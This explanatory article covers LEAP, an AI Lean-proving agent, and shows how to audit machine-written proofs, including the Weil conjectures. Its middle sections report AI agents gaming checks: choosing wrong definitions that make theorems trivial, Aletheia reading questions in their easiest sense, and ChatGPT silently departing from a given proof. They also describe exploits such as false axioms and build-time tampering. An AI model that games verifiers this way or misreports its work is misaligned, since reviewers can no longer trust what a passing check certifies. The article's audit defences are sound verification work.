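The paper's abstract compares LEAP's 70 percent with Aristotle's 48 percent and with less than 10 percent for general models working in one shot. A single try succeeded about 2 percent of the time on average, which fits the last figure, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 12 percent with 128 tries per problem. The abstract also leaves out the strongest competitor, Numina's agent with Opus 4.5, which reached 60 percent. The most useful comparison for judging LEAP's design is with Numina's agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because both use the same model. LEAP solved more than twice as many problems. This comparison may be a little unfair to Numina, whose agent normally uses Opus.

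LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory. The 18 problems it failed to solve were 12 of the 14 in geometry and 6 of the 8 advanced ones in combinatorics. None of the other systems solved more than one geometry problem. Kung and colleagues attribute the poor geometry results to a known difficulty of expressing Olympiad geometry in Lean without special tools, but they offer no similar explanation for combinatorics.

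The results also depend on the language model, though perhaps less than expected. In single runs on the basic problems, LEAP solved 26 of 30 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27 with Opus 4.5 assisted by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 25 in the main experiment. Differences of one or two problems could easily be due to chance, and nearly all the unsolved basic problems are in geometry.

### Which parts of LEAP matter

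In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Kung and colleagues report three ablations.

The first test used only the direct-proof stage on the 30 basic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 problems with one initial attempt and up to 20 revisions, but only 6 with 128 independent tries. Goedel-Prover solved 2 with revisions, down from 3 with independent tries. It was trained to write Lean, but apparently didn't learn to use error messages. These results are good evidence for building LEAP on a general model.

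They next replaced the graph with a tree, in which branches cannot share lemmas, and the number of solved problems fell from 42 to 34. Four of the eight lost problems were in advanced algebra and number theory, where long proofs have more chances to reuse a lemma. Even the tree version did much better than Hilbert, which also divides goals into smaller ones. Hilbert's search can return to nearly the same subgoal many times, and Kung and colleagues allowed each run up to seven days.

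The evidence that the reviewer helps comes from a single problem, Putnam A5. LEAP needed both of its runs to solve it, and without the reviewer it failed eight times. Kung and colleagues traced the failures to circular reasoning. The goal was to show that two collections of permutations have the same size. LEAP replaced the names of the collections with their definitions and made the result a lemma. To prove this lemma, it put the names back, which produced a new lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted every step. Because the copy had a different name, LEAP treated it as a new goal and repeated these steps until the search budget ran out.

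A simple program could catch an exact copy like this one. Catching a lemma that restates the goal in different terms would be much harder, and seems to require a reviewer with some mathematical ability. The paper doesn't report how often the reviewer wrongly rejects a good plan.

### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, many still open, and they have become a popular test for AI systems. Kung and colleagues report two experiments with them that differ in how much help LEAP received.

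In the first, LEAP started from a written proof. Erdős problem 457 concerns the run of log n consecutive whole numbers just after n. Any run of that length contains a multiple of every prime up to log n. The problem asks whether, for infinitely many n, every prime up to slightly more than twice log n also divides at least one number in the run. Mathematicians had already settled this question. A language model reconstructed the known proof in prose, and LEAP then formalized it in Lean without anyone writing Lean by hand.

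In the second experiment, LEAP proved all nine of a set of problems that another system, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved. It had only the formal statements and definitions, with no reference proofs or web access. This is closer to reproduction than the first experiment, and more impressive. But the result doesn't measure LEAP's success rate on Erdős problems in general, because an AI system had already proved all nine in Lean before they were selected.

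Erdős problem 527 also comes up in connection with LEAP, although the paper does not discuss it. It concerns sums of the form

±a₁z ± a₂z² ± a₃z³ ± ...,

where a coin toss decides each sign and z is a point on the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. At some points the running total may settle down to a value, in which case the series converges there. Dvoretzky and Erdős proved in 1959 that if every coefficient is at least as large as 1/√n, then with probability 1 the series converges nowhere on the circle. In 1961 Erdős asked whether this is the exact boundary. If the coefficients become vanishingly small compared with 1/√n, is there always a point of convergence?

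Michelen and Sawhney (2025), in *Convergent points for random power series on the unit circle*, proved that, with probability 1, the series converges at some point on the circle. Their basic idea is to cut the series into blocks, say from term N to term N². At any one point, the running total is unlikely to stay small throughout the block. But points more than about 1/N² apart behave almost independently, which gives around N² chances, so the total stays small at many points. At each of these, it will probably fail to stay small in the next block, from N² to N⁴. By then, however, points much closer together have also become nearly independent, so there are many new points to try near each earlier one, and the total stays small at enough of them. The process can therefore continue through every block, and the series converges at the limits of the resulting sequences of points.

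Michelen and Sawhney's proof dates from September 2025, so a Lean proof by LEAP in 2026 would not be a discovery. It would be a formalization if LEAP had the published argument, and a reproduction if not. Translating the argument faithfully would be hard because it relies on several substantial theorems, such as the large sieve inequality and the Gaussian correlation inequality, which would also need Lean versions.

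### LEAP in a team of agents

Teamwork-LEAP produced the November result on the Weil conjectures, and there is little public information about how Google combined LEAP and /teamwork. Kung and colleagues revised their paper on 13 November, the day of the announcement, but didn't mention the combination. Readers have to infer the rest from how the two systems work separately.

Google would have good reason to combine LEAP with agent teams. LEAP's simple search works on one branch at a time, whereas a team of agents could prove many of a sketch's lemmas in parallel. The Orchestrator could also use the graph to see which milestones depend on which. Formalizing the Weil conjectures probably requires dividing the work in some such way. LEAP wrote over 5,000 lines of Lean for part of Knuth's problem of three directed cycles, and the reported length for the Weil conjectures is about 360 times that.

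Definitions are harder. Kung and colleagues chose Olympiad problems partly because they require only elementary mathematics, so LEAP wouldn't have to build a modern theory first, as research mathematics often requires. LEAP can introduce a definition in a blueprint and abandon an unproductive sketch, but the paper describes no procedure for changing a definition on which hundreds of finished lemmas already depend. An agent team might handle this better. A Critic could compare each definition with the textbook before other agents build on it, and the fallback steps of the Long Proof pattern could send the team back to an earlier fork. It is unknown whether Teamwork-LEAP works this way.

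If the figures from 金融界 are right, each call produced an average of about 62 lines of finished Lean (1.8 million lines divided by 28,800 calls). In LEAP, even an easy lemma takes one request for the prose argument and another for the Lean version, and failed drafts add more requests without adding lines to the final proof. A "call" may therefore be something larger than a single request to a model, such as a whole run of LEAP on one lemma.

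It is also unclear who supplied the written mathematics that Teamwork-LEAP translated, and how detailed it was. For Knuth's problem, however, the paper's acknowledgements thank Mirrokni and three other people for providing the informal proof.

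## What a passing Lean check guarantees

When Lean accepts a theorem, its kernel has confirmed that the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The pair of blue check marks that the editor then shows beside the theorem is enough for everyday work among people who trust one another. Lean's developers recommend stricter checks for proofs that may be "malicious", and they include all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Even without intending harm, an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its file may find a loophole that a dishonest person would have looked for.

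### Listing the axioms

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, or statements accepted without proof:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
- `Classical.choice`: a proof may pick a member of any nonempty collection, even without a rule for picking one. The principle that every statement is either true or false depends on this axiom.
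- `Quot.sound`: if mathematicians decide to treat certain objects as the same, such as the hours 1 and 13 on a clock face, Lean can treat them as equal.

These are uncontroversial, but any file can declare more, and Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language's manual, warns that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. One false axiom is enough to prove anything:

```lean
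axiom trust_me : False

theorem sum_is_five : 2 + 2 = 5 := trust_me.elim

#print axioms sum_is_five
-- 'sum_is_five' depends on axioms: [trust_me]
```

The kernel accepts this theorem because it does follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms` exposes the trick by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, including those used only by a lemma many steps back. A theorem can have its blue check marks even if an earlier lemma it relies on still contains a forgotten `sorry`, but the list will then include `sorryAx`.

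Names containing `_native` may also appear. They mean that a compiled program did some calculation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it. The proof then relies on Lean's whole compiler, which is much larger than the kernel.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have asked for centuries whether any perfect number is odd. The following file seems to settle the question in a few lines:

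```lean
import Mathlib

/-- A number is perfect if its divisors add up to the number itself. -/
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem no_odd_perfect (n : ℕ) (hn : 1 < n) (hodd : Odd n) :
    ¬ IsPerfect n := by
  intro h
  rw [IsPerfect, Nat.sum_divisors_eq_sum_properDivisors_add_self] at h
  have h1 : 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ n.properDivisors, d :=
    Finset.single_le_sum (f := fun d => d) (fun _ _ => Nat.zero_le _)
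      (Nat.one_mem_properDivisors_iff_one_lt.mpr hn)
  omega

#print axioms no_odd_perfect
-- 'no_odd_perfect' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

The file defines perfect numbers incorrectly, although it contains no `sorry`, uses only the standard axioms, and has a theorem statement that looks right. The definition sums `n.divisors`, which in Mathlib includes n itself, so for 6 the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The theorem assumes that n is greater than 1, which seems harmless because nobody calls 0 or 1 perfect. Any such n has at least the divisors 1 and n, which add up to more than n. No number above 1, odd or even, is therefore perfect by this definition, so the theorem is trivially true.

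A careful reader could notice that the proof never uses `hodd`, the assumption that n is odd. Testing the definition on a number known to be perfect, such as 6, is more reliable, because an attempt to prove `IsPerfect 6` would fail at once. Replacing `divisors` with `properDivisors` fixes the definition, and the short proof no longer works.

Agents may be especially prone to this sort of mistake, because a wrong definition often makes a theorem easier to prove. In a paper quoted by InfoQ (2026), Google researchers reported a similar problem with Aletheia, an earlier mathematics agent, which tended to misread ambiguous questions in whichever way made them easiest to answer.

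People make such mistakes as well. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unproved statements in Lean, warns that a formal version can differ subtly from the original and relies on careful human review to prevent this. But in a February discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Ralf Stephan pointed to wrongly formalized Erdős problems in the collection and attributed the errors partly to Erdős's wording, which was sloppy by formal standards. For example, a problem may tacitly concern only large n, so the literal Lean version has a trivial counterexample at n = 1.

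### When the paper and the code differ

Even when the final statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof it is supposed to check. The best-documented case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions to these equations can become infinite in finite time, along with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results.

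*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. In a second case, the paper's estimate depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean estimate depends on two and is proved by a different method.

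The Lean code still proves the final theorem, using a different argument from the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, but Lean has not checked its argument, so a mathematician who wants to use the stronger lemma would have to verify it in some other way.

They show how this can happen with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, based on the factorization

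p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the right-hand side is −1, but p(0) = 1. ChatGPT silently used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took the successful check as confirmation of the written proof would have been wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to the stopping rule. The AI revises its Lean code until Lean accepts some proof of the statement, whether or not it follows the original proof. LEAP has the same stopping rule, so when it formalizes a textbook theorem, the result is strong evidence for the theorem but weaker evidence that the textbook's proof has no gaps.

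The paper also argues that no computer program can correctly resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. An agent or a person may still be able to translate a particular paper faithfully.

### How outsiders can audit a proof

An auditor can leave the proof to the kernel and concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses. For example, the statement of the three-dimensional Kakeya theorem takes only a line or two on the public leaderboard of lean-eval, Lean's benchmark. The theorem is that any set K containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction has dimension 3, written `dimH K = 3`. The definition of `dimH` comes from Mathlib, and many people have used it. But the condition on K, `IsKakeya`, is defined in the benchmark, so the auditor has to check that it doesn't make the theorem easy, for example by requiring K to contain a solid ball.

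People who publish a proof can make the translation easier to check by listing the main results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release whose index lists twelve main results, with the Lean name, file and axioms of each. A reader can start with those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The index gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human review was still to come.

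Another safeguard is to require solvers to prove theorems that hold only for the right definition. One lean-eval problem lets solvers supply their own definition of the Jacobian of a curve, a standard object in algebraic geometry, but they must prove that each map of a certain kind from the curve passes through the Jacobian in exactly one way. A solver who defined every Jacobian as a single point could not prove this.

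After reading the statement, an auditor can rebuild the project from its source code and run stricter checks. Each check in this table covers the problems in the rows above it as well:

| Check | Further problems it catches |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks | Gaps or `sorry` in the theorem itself; honest bugs in commands such as `ring` |
| `#print axioms` | `sorry` in earlier lemmas; extra axioms |
| `lean4checker` | Theorems that entered the project without passing through the kernel |
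| Comparator | Altered statements or definitions; hostile code; a bug in only one of several kernels |

The program lean4checker reruns Lean's kernel on the proofs that Lean stored while building the project. A determined attacker could still get around this check, because a Lean project can run arbitrary code during the build and could tamper with the computer that does the checking.

Lean's *Comparator* is designed for that situation. Someone the auditor trusts first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. The solver then submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do, and exports the finished proof to be checked outside the sandbox. It accepts the solution only if the statement and all the definitions it depends on match the challenge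 exactly, the proof uses only permitted axioms, and every selected kernel accepts the proof.

Comparator would reject a solution if an agent's file changed `properDivisors` to `divisors` in the challenge's correct definition of perfect numbers, but it would accept a worthless proof if the challenge itself contained that mistake. For this reason, one participant in a Lean Zulip Chat Archive discussion wanted challenge files to import nothing outside Mathlib, which leaves fewer unfamiliar definitions to check.

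lean-eval applies this method to AI systems. Solvers write their proofs in files of their own and leave the challenge file alone, and a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. Axiom's prover led the table in November 2026 with 264 problems.

The kernel could also have a bug, so auditors can check a proof with several. Lean now comes with extra kernels, including nanoda, which was written independently in Rust. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs kernels on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them mainly by how few invalid proofs they accept. A false theorem would have to pass every kernel an auditor uses, which is unlikely unless they share a bug.

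### Does the length of a proof matter?

A proof's length has little effect on its correctness once it passes the check. A tired referee may miss a mistake late in a 500-page paper, but the kernel checks every line equally strictly. The 1.8 million lines reported for the Weil conjectures could be sound even if nobody reads them. A theorem with a short proof and 10,000 lines of new definitions would be harder to audit than one with a million-line proof and a statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions.

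Length matters a great deal for reuse, because long, repetitive code is slower to repair and to connect with Mathlib. Lean and Mathlib keep changing, and someone has to repair old code when it stops working. A project may also define its own version of a concept that Mathlib already has, and its theorems then don't apply to Mathlib's version until someone proves that the two agree.

The dispute over sphere packing began with such code. Maryna Viazovska proved how to pack spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions, and a group of mathematicians spent two years translating her proof into Lean. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. finished the translation with its AI system, Gauss. Sidharth Hariharan, a member of the group, told Scientific American that the group had planned to use part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis.

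*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group tried to clean up the machine's code, then threw it away and wrote a better version, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and their five colleagues are experts on formalization, and several of them maintain Mathlib, although they speak only for themselves. They draw a similar lesson from Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. Buzzard praised it and carried on with his own formalization of a more modern proof.

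Avigad and colleagues argue that because nobody seriously doubted these theorems, the code is worth little unless others can build on it. They fear that companies will spend millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses and discourage people from doing the work well. "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," they write. They want AI to work with people on a much larger library of good quality. They also accept that the check itself is valuable when the result is new, as with the one on the Navier–Stokes equations.

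DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go much further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, calling OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers industrial pollution. They argue that mathematicians have limited attention and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use it up. In 1979, they had argued with Alan Perlis that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it. Their objection has less force against formalizing a classic theorem, which people have already read, criticized and used for decades.

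The case for very large machine-written proofs is clearest in software. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. Signal's users need the encryption to work, and hardly any will want to generalize the proof.

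Others also defend large-scale formalization in mathematics. At Meta, Rammal, Patel and colleagues used a team of agents to build a library called Atlas. They conclude that formalizing the core of graduate-level mathematics is now technically and economically feasible, and that this opens the way to automatic checking of both human and machine research. De Moura thinks formal mathematics is easier to read than to write and that AI can explain it. If so, unreadable code may be a smaller obstacle than it seems.

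The two sides are partly talking about different products, certificates and libraries. A certificate needs only a sound proof of the right statement, while a library also needs good definitions and code that people can maintain. Agents might eventually turn certificates into library code. *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) describes the sphere-packing work as "canonising a verification" and ends with the prospect of automating that step. For now, developers competing on Lean's benchmark, lean-eval, have little incentive to train systems to do this, since the benchmark deliberately does not score readability or reuse.

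### Formal Papers and the need for human review

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a far larger collection of machine-written Lean. By 5 December it covered 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science, according to a count cited in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. Gemini 4 did at least part of the work. The collection's sections start with mathematics from before 1500, but the oldest sections were still empty.

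According to the project's notice, the formalizations contain no `sorry` and the Lean kernel accepts them. Google DeepMind says some things still "require human verification", including whether the Lean statements match the papers.

The notice also includes a request to check the "megatheorems", which are known results that the papers rely on but that nobody has yet proved in the library. The project therefore adds them as axioms. If the AI has stated one wrongly, the axiom may be false, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything, as in the 2 + 2 = 5 example. The project records which papers depend on which megatheorems. Comparator would reject those papers' proofs if it allowed only the three standard axioms.

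*倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (新智元, 2026) reports that the AI marked an important claim as refuted in 1,109 records, about 4 percent of the total. Google DeepMind warns against reading these marks as a list of wrong papers. The AI may have mistranslated a claim or missed an assumption that specialists take for granted. A paper's authors could often tell which, but the records are labeled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that nobody had yet asked them. 新智元 calculates that one person checking a paper a day would need 76 years to work through the whole collection.

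## The Weil conjectures and other classic theorems checked in Lean

The Weil conjectures are about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. They connect the counts across an infinite series of ever larger systems, and connect those counts with the shape that the same equations describe over the complex numbers. André Weil published them in 1949, and Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest of them in 1974.

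### Counting the points on a curve

Take the numbers 0 to 4 and replace every result by its remainder after division by 5, so that 3 + 4 = 2 and 2 × 3 = 1. Division works too, except by 0, and mathematicians call such a system a field. Now consider the curve

y² = x³ + x + 1

over the field with 5 elements. The squares in this field are 0, 1 and 4. If x is 0, 2 or 3, the right-hand side is 1, and y can be 1 or 4. If x is 4, the right-hand side is 4, and y can be 2 or 3. If x is 1, the right-hand side is 3, which is not a square. This gives 8 solutions, and Lean can confirm the number by trying all 25 pairs:

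```lean
import Mathlib

example : (Finset.univ.filter fun P : ZMod 5 × ZMod 5 =>
    P.2 ^ 2 = P.1 ^ 3 + P.1 + 1).card = 8 := by
  decide +kernel
```

Geometers also count one point "at infinity", where the curve leaves the plane, so the total is N₁ = 9.

Larger fields, with 25 elements, 125 elements and so on, contain this one. The field with 25 elements consists of the expressions a + b√2, where a and b run from 0 to 4. None of the five original numbers has the square 2, so √2 is a new element. Nₘ denotes the number of points on the curve when x and y may come from the field with 5ᵐ elements.

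A rough guess for Nₘ is 5ᵐ + 1. Half of the nonzero elements of each field have two square roots and the other half have none, so each x should give one point on average, and infinity adds one more. According to the Weil conjectures, the error in this guess has a simple form:

Nₘ = 5ᵐ + 1 − αᵐ − βᵐ.

Here α and β are complex numbers that stay the same for every m, and their product is 5. Since N₁ = 9, their sum is −3. They are therefore (−3 + i√11)/2 and (−3 − i√11)/2, and both have size √5, about 2.24.

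The formula now predicts every other count. For m = 2,

α² + β² = (α + β)² − 2αβ = 9 − 10 = −1,

so N₂ = 25 + 1 + 1 = 27. A direct count agrees. In the larger field every one of the original five numbers is a square, so the five original values of x give two points each, or 10 in all. Of the 20 new values of x, 8 make the right-hand side a square, which adds 16 points. Infinity makes 27. For m = 3, the same method gives 108.

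Weil combined all the counts into one expression, the zeta function. For a set of equations X, *The Weil conjectures and examples* (2019), a set of lecture notes, defines it as

Z(X,t) = exp(N₁t + N₂t²/2 + N₃t³/3 + ...).

The definition looks odd, but it turns sums of powers into products. If Nₘ were simply αᵐ, the series in the brackets would be −log(1 − αt), and Z would be 1/(1 − αt). The formula for the curve has four such terms, two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, so

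Z(X,t) = (1 − αt)(1 − βt) / ((1 − t)(1 − 5t)) = (1 + 3t + 5t²) / ((1 − t)(1 − 5t)).

A fraction with a handful of coefficients now encodes the infinite list of counts. Its numerator is zero at t = 1/α and t = 1/β, which both have absolute value 1/√5.

For a curve like this one, an elliptic curve, the proof is fairly short. A geometric rule lets mathematicians add points on the curve, with the point at infinity as zero. Let F be the map that raises both coordinates of a point to the fifth power, called the Frobenius map. A point P has its coordinates in the field with 5 elements exactly when F(P) = P. For whole numbers r and s, the map that sends P to rP + sF(P) has a degree, roughly the number of points that land in the same place. The degree turns out to be

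r² − 3rs + 5s².

With r = 1 and s = −1, the expression equals 9, the number of points with P − F(P) = 0. The expression is a degree, so it is never negative and cannot have two different real roots. Its discriminant, 9 − 20 = −11, is indeed negative. For any elliptic curve over a field with q elements, the same argument shows that α and β have size √q and that N₁ is within 2√q of q + 1.

In *The Weil Conjectures for Abelian Varieties*, Lheem and Lucantoni prove the formula for the zeta function and the size of the roots for abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Their proof also uses maps from the variety to itself. This method isn't available for most varieties, which have no addition of points.

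### The four statements

The general theorem is about a smooth projective variety X of dimension n over a field with q elements. A variety is the set of solutions of some polynomial equations. "Projective" means that it includes its points at infinity, and "smooth" that it has no corners or crossings. X should also be in one piece, and remain so over larger fields. The conjectures are:

1. Rationality. The zeta function is a fraction of polynomials with whole-number coefficients,

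   Z(X,t) = P₁(t)P₃(t)⋯P₂ₙ₋₁(t) / (P₀(t)P₂(t)⋯P₂ₙ(t)),

   where P₀(t) = 1 − t and P₂ₙ(t) = 1 − qⁿt.

2. The functional equation. The values at t and at 1/(qⁿt) determine each other:

   Z(X, 1/(qⁿt)) = ± q^(nE/2) · t^E · Z(X,t),

   where E is the degree of P₀ minus the degree of P₁ plus the degree of P₂, and so on.

3. Betti numbers. If X comes from a smooth variety over the complex numbers, by reducing its equations modulo a prime, then the degree of Pᵢ is the i-th Betti number of the complex variety. Betti numbers count the holes of each dimension in a shape.

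4. The Riemann hypothesis over finite fields. Every root of Pᵢ has size q^(−i/2).

In the example, n = 1 and the three polynomials are 1 − t, 1 + 3t + 5t² and 1 − 5t. Their degrees are 1, 2 and 1, so E = 0, and the functional equation reduces to Z(X, 1/(5t)) = Z(X,t). Over the complex numbers, the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 describes the surface of a doughnut. Its Betti numbers are also 1, 2 and 1, because it has one piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. One could therefore predict from the doughnut's shape alone that two numbers, α and β, are enough to correct the guess 5ᵐ + 1 for every m.

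The fourth statement is named after the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If t = q⁻ˢ, then a root of size q^(−1/2) corresponds to a number s with real part 1/2, which is where the Riemann hypothesis places the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function. The two are separate statements, but readers can easily confuse them when news reports shorten "the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields" to "the Riemann hypothesis".

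The conditions on X matter to anyone who reads a Lean version. The curve y² = x³ + x² crosses itself at the point (0, 0), so it isn't smooth. It has exactly 5ᵐ points over the field with 5ᵐ elements, and its zeta function is

1/(1 − 5t) = (1 − t) / ((1 − t)(1 − 5t)).

The numerator has a root of size 1 instead of 1/√5, so the fourth statement fails. If the definition instead left out the point at infinity on the original curve, the zeta function would still be a fraction, (1 + 3t + 5t²)/(1 − 5t), but the functional equation would fail. Agents could not prove the full theorem with either definition, because it would be false. The more dangerous mistake is to define "smooth" or "projective" so strictly that hardly any variety satisfies the definition.

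### From Weil to Deligne

Weil had already proved the conjectures for curves. *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (Milne, 2015) describes how this work led Weil to the general statement, which then drove much of the progress in algebraic geometry for decades. He also checked some higher-dimensional examples, given by equations in which every term is a power of a single variable.

The strategy for a general proof came from topology. The points that Nₘ counts are those that stay in place when the Frobenius map acts m times. Topologists had a formula, due to Solomon Lefschetz, for counting the fixed points of a map on an ordinary shape. It uses the shape's cohomology, a series of vector spaces H⁰, H¹, H², ... whose dimensions are the Betti numbers. A map from the shape to itself acts on each of these spaces as a matrix. If something similar held over finite fields, the count would be

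Nₘ = trace of Fᵐ on H⁰ − trace of Fᵐ on H¹ + trace of Fᵐ on H² − ...

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so this is a sum of powers with plus and minus signs, as in the example. Rationality follows at once. Poincaré duality, a symmetry between Hⁱ and H²ⁿ⁻ⁱ, gives the functional equation. But in 1949 nobody had a theory of cohomology with these properties for varieties over finite fields.

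Bernard Dwork proved rationality in 1960 without one. He worked with the p-adic numbers, in which a whole number counts as small if a high power of the prime p divides it, and showed that the zeta function is a quotient of two power series that converge for every p-adic t. If a power series with whole-number coefficients is such a quotient, and its coefficients do not grow too fast in the ordinary sense, it must be a quotient of two polynomials.

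Alexander Grothendieck, with Michael Artin and others, built the missing theory, étale cohomology, in the early 1960s. It replaces the open regions of ordinary topology, which are useless over a finite field, with certain maps into the variety. Grothendieck and his colleagues established the fixed-point formula, Poincaré duality and the agreement with Betti numbers, and so proved every statement except the fourth. Grothendieck proposed to prove the fourth using new "standard conjectures", which Milne's survey also covers, but Deligne proved it without them.

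Deligne cut the variety into slices, using a family of hyperplanes called a Lefschetz pencil. Almost all the slices are smooth, and the few exceptions have the mildest singularity possible. Moving a slice around one of these exceptions and back to where it started changes its cohomology by a matrix. David Kazhdan and Grigory Margulis proved that these matrices generate almost every symmetry they could, which gave Deligne precise control over the zeta functions of the family.

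The next step adapts a method that Robert Rankin had used for modular forms in 1939. Suppose that several power series start with 1 and have no negative coefficients. No coefficient of any one of them can then exceed the corresponding coefficient of their product, so each series converges wherever the product does. Deligne arranged for the zeta functions of the slices to have this property and knew where their product converged. The result was a bound on the eigenvalues of the Frobenius map, but one that was too large. In the middle cohomology of a variety of even dimension n, an eigenvalue α should have size q^(n/2), and the argument gave only

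|α| ≤ q^(n/2 + 1/2).

To remove the error, Deligne applied the same bound to k copies of the variety multiplied together. The product has dimension kn, and αᵏ is one of its eigenvalues. So

|α|ᵏ ≤ q^(kn/2 + 1/2), and therefore |α| ≤ q^(n/2 + 1/(2k)).

For a surface over the field with 5 elements, the correct value of |α| is 5. The first bound is about 11.2. Using ten copies reduces it to 5.42, and using a hundred reduces it to 5.04. Since the number of copies, k, can be arbitrarily large, |α| is at most q^(n/2). By Poincaré duality, qⁿ/α is also an eigenvalue and satisfies the same bound, so |α| is at least q^(n/2) and therefore equal to it.

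凤凰网's *数学界疯狂48小时！有限域黎曼猜想也被GPT-6 Astra攻克了* (2026) describes Deligne's work as two papers totaling more than 150 pages. Most of those pages are in the 1980 sequel, which proves a more general theorem. The 1974 paper completes the proof of the Weil conjectures in only 35 pages. It is this short because it relies on thousands of pages of seminar notes by Grothendieck's school.

### What a formal proof needs

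Anyone who formalizes Deligne's paper must also formalize the theorems it cites from the seminar notes, because a Lean proof can use a theorem only if it is already in Lean. By 2025, Mathlib had many of the necessary definitions but very few of the large theorems. The table gives a rough picture.

| Ingredient | Use | In Mathlib by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finite fields, polynomials, power series | Defining the counts and the zeta function | Yes |
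| Schemes, the modern version of varieties | Stating the theorem | Basic theory |
| Étale maps, sheaves, derived categories | Defining étale cohomology | Basic theory |
| Fixed-point formula and Poincaré duality for étale cohomology | Rationality and the functional equation | No |
| Comparison with the cohomology of complex varieties | Betti numbers | No |
| Lefschetz pencils and the theorem of Kazhdan and Margulis | Deligne's slices | No |

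In May 2026, de Moura estimated that Mathlib needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research mathematics. Definitions are usually easier than proofs, though. A few pages are enough to define étale cohomology, but the proof of Poincaré duality for it takes up a large part of a book.

With `sorry` in place of the missing proofs, some agents could start on Deligne's argument while others proved the fixed-point formula. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematics and AI, points out that mathematicians could even use `sorry` in place of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and rigorously formalize results that depend on it.

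The fourth statement also has other proofs that could be formalized. Gérard Laumon published one in 1987 that replaces much of Deligne's geometry with a version of the Fourier transform. Kiran Kedlaya later gave one that uses p-adic cohomology throughout, which is closer to Dwork's approach. Each proof would require a different library, and the choice of proof affects which parts of the finished code other mathematicians might reuse.

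### What is known about the Teamwork-LEAP run

There is little evidence about the run. The figures of 1.8 million lines and about 28,800 calls come from the AI-written item in 金融界, and Mirrokni's introduction to the results gives neither. The item credits Teamwork-LEAP with formalizing "the Weil conjectures" but doesn't specify which statements the agents proved.

That could describe very different achievements. The most ambitious version would contain all four statements for every smooth projective variety. A version with only the first and fourth would still be a major result and would be easier to check, since its statement needs no complex topology. A version for curves alone would be far less impressive, because several proofs for curves avoid étale cohomology. A proof for curves would be surprisingly long at 1.8 million lines, so the general theorem seems much more likely, but only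 the Lean statement could show which version was proved.

金融界 doesn't report which proof the agents followed, which books or papers they had, or how long they took. It also doesn't say whether the agents built étale cohomology from scratch or started from a human-written library. The article doesn't describe the human contribution, and Mirrokni's remark about collaboration with human experts covers all the November projects together. Experts could have supplied anything from the name of the theorem to a detailed blueprint with hundreds of lemmas.

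Outside assessments are hard to find. Number theorists could judge whether the definitions are standard, and Lean experts could judge whether the code is fit for reuse, but both would need the files, and 金融界 does not say where to get them.

The Weil conjectures are also the only classic theorem that 金融界 names. Fraga refers to mathematical proofs in the plural, so Google's agents may have formalized others.

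### A six-page proof a week later

A week after Google's announcement, a shorter proof appeared than the one the agents presumably formalized. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, written with Claude, of the original Riemann hypothesis. According to 凤凰网, a footnote in Alpöge's notes suggested that a clever choice of signs might also give a direct proof of the Weil conjectures.

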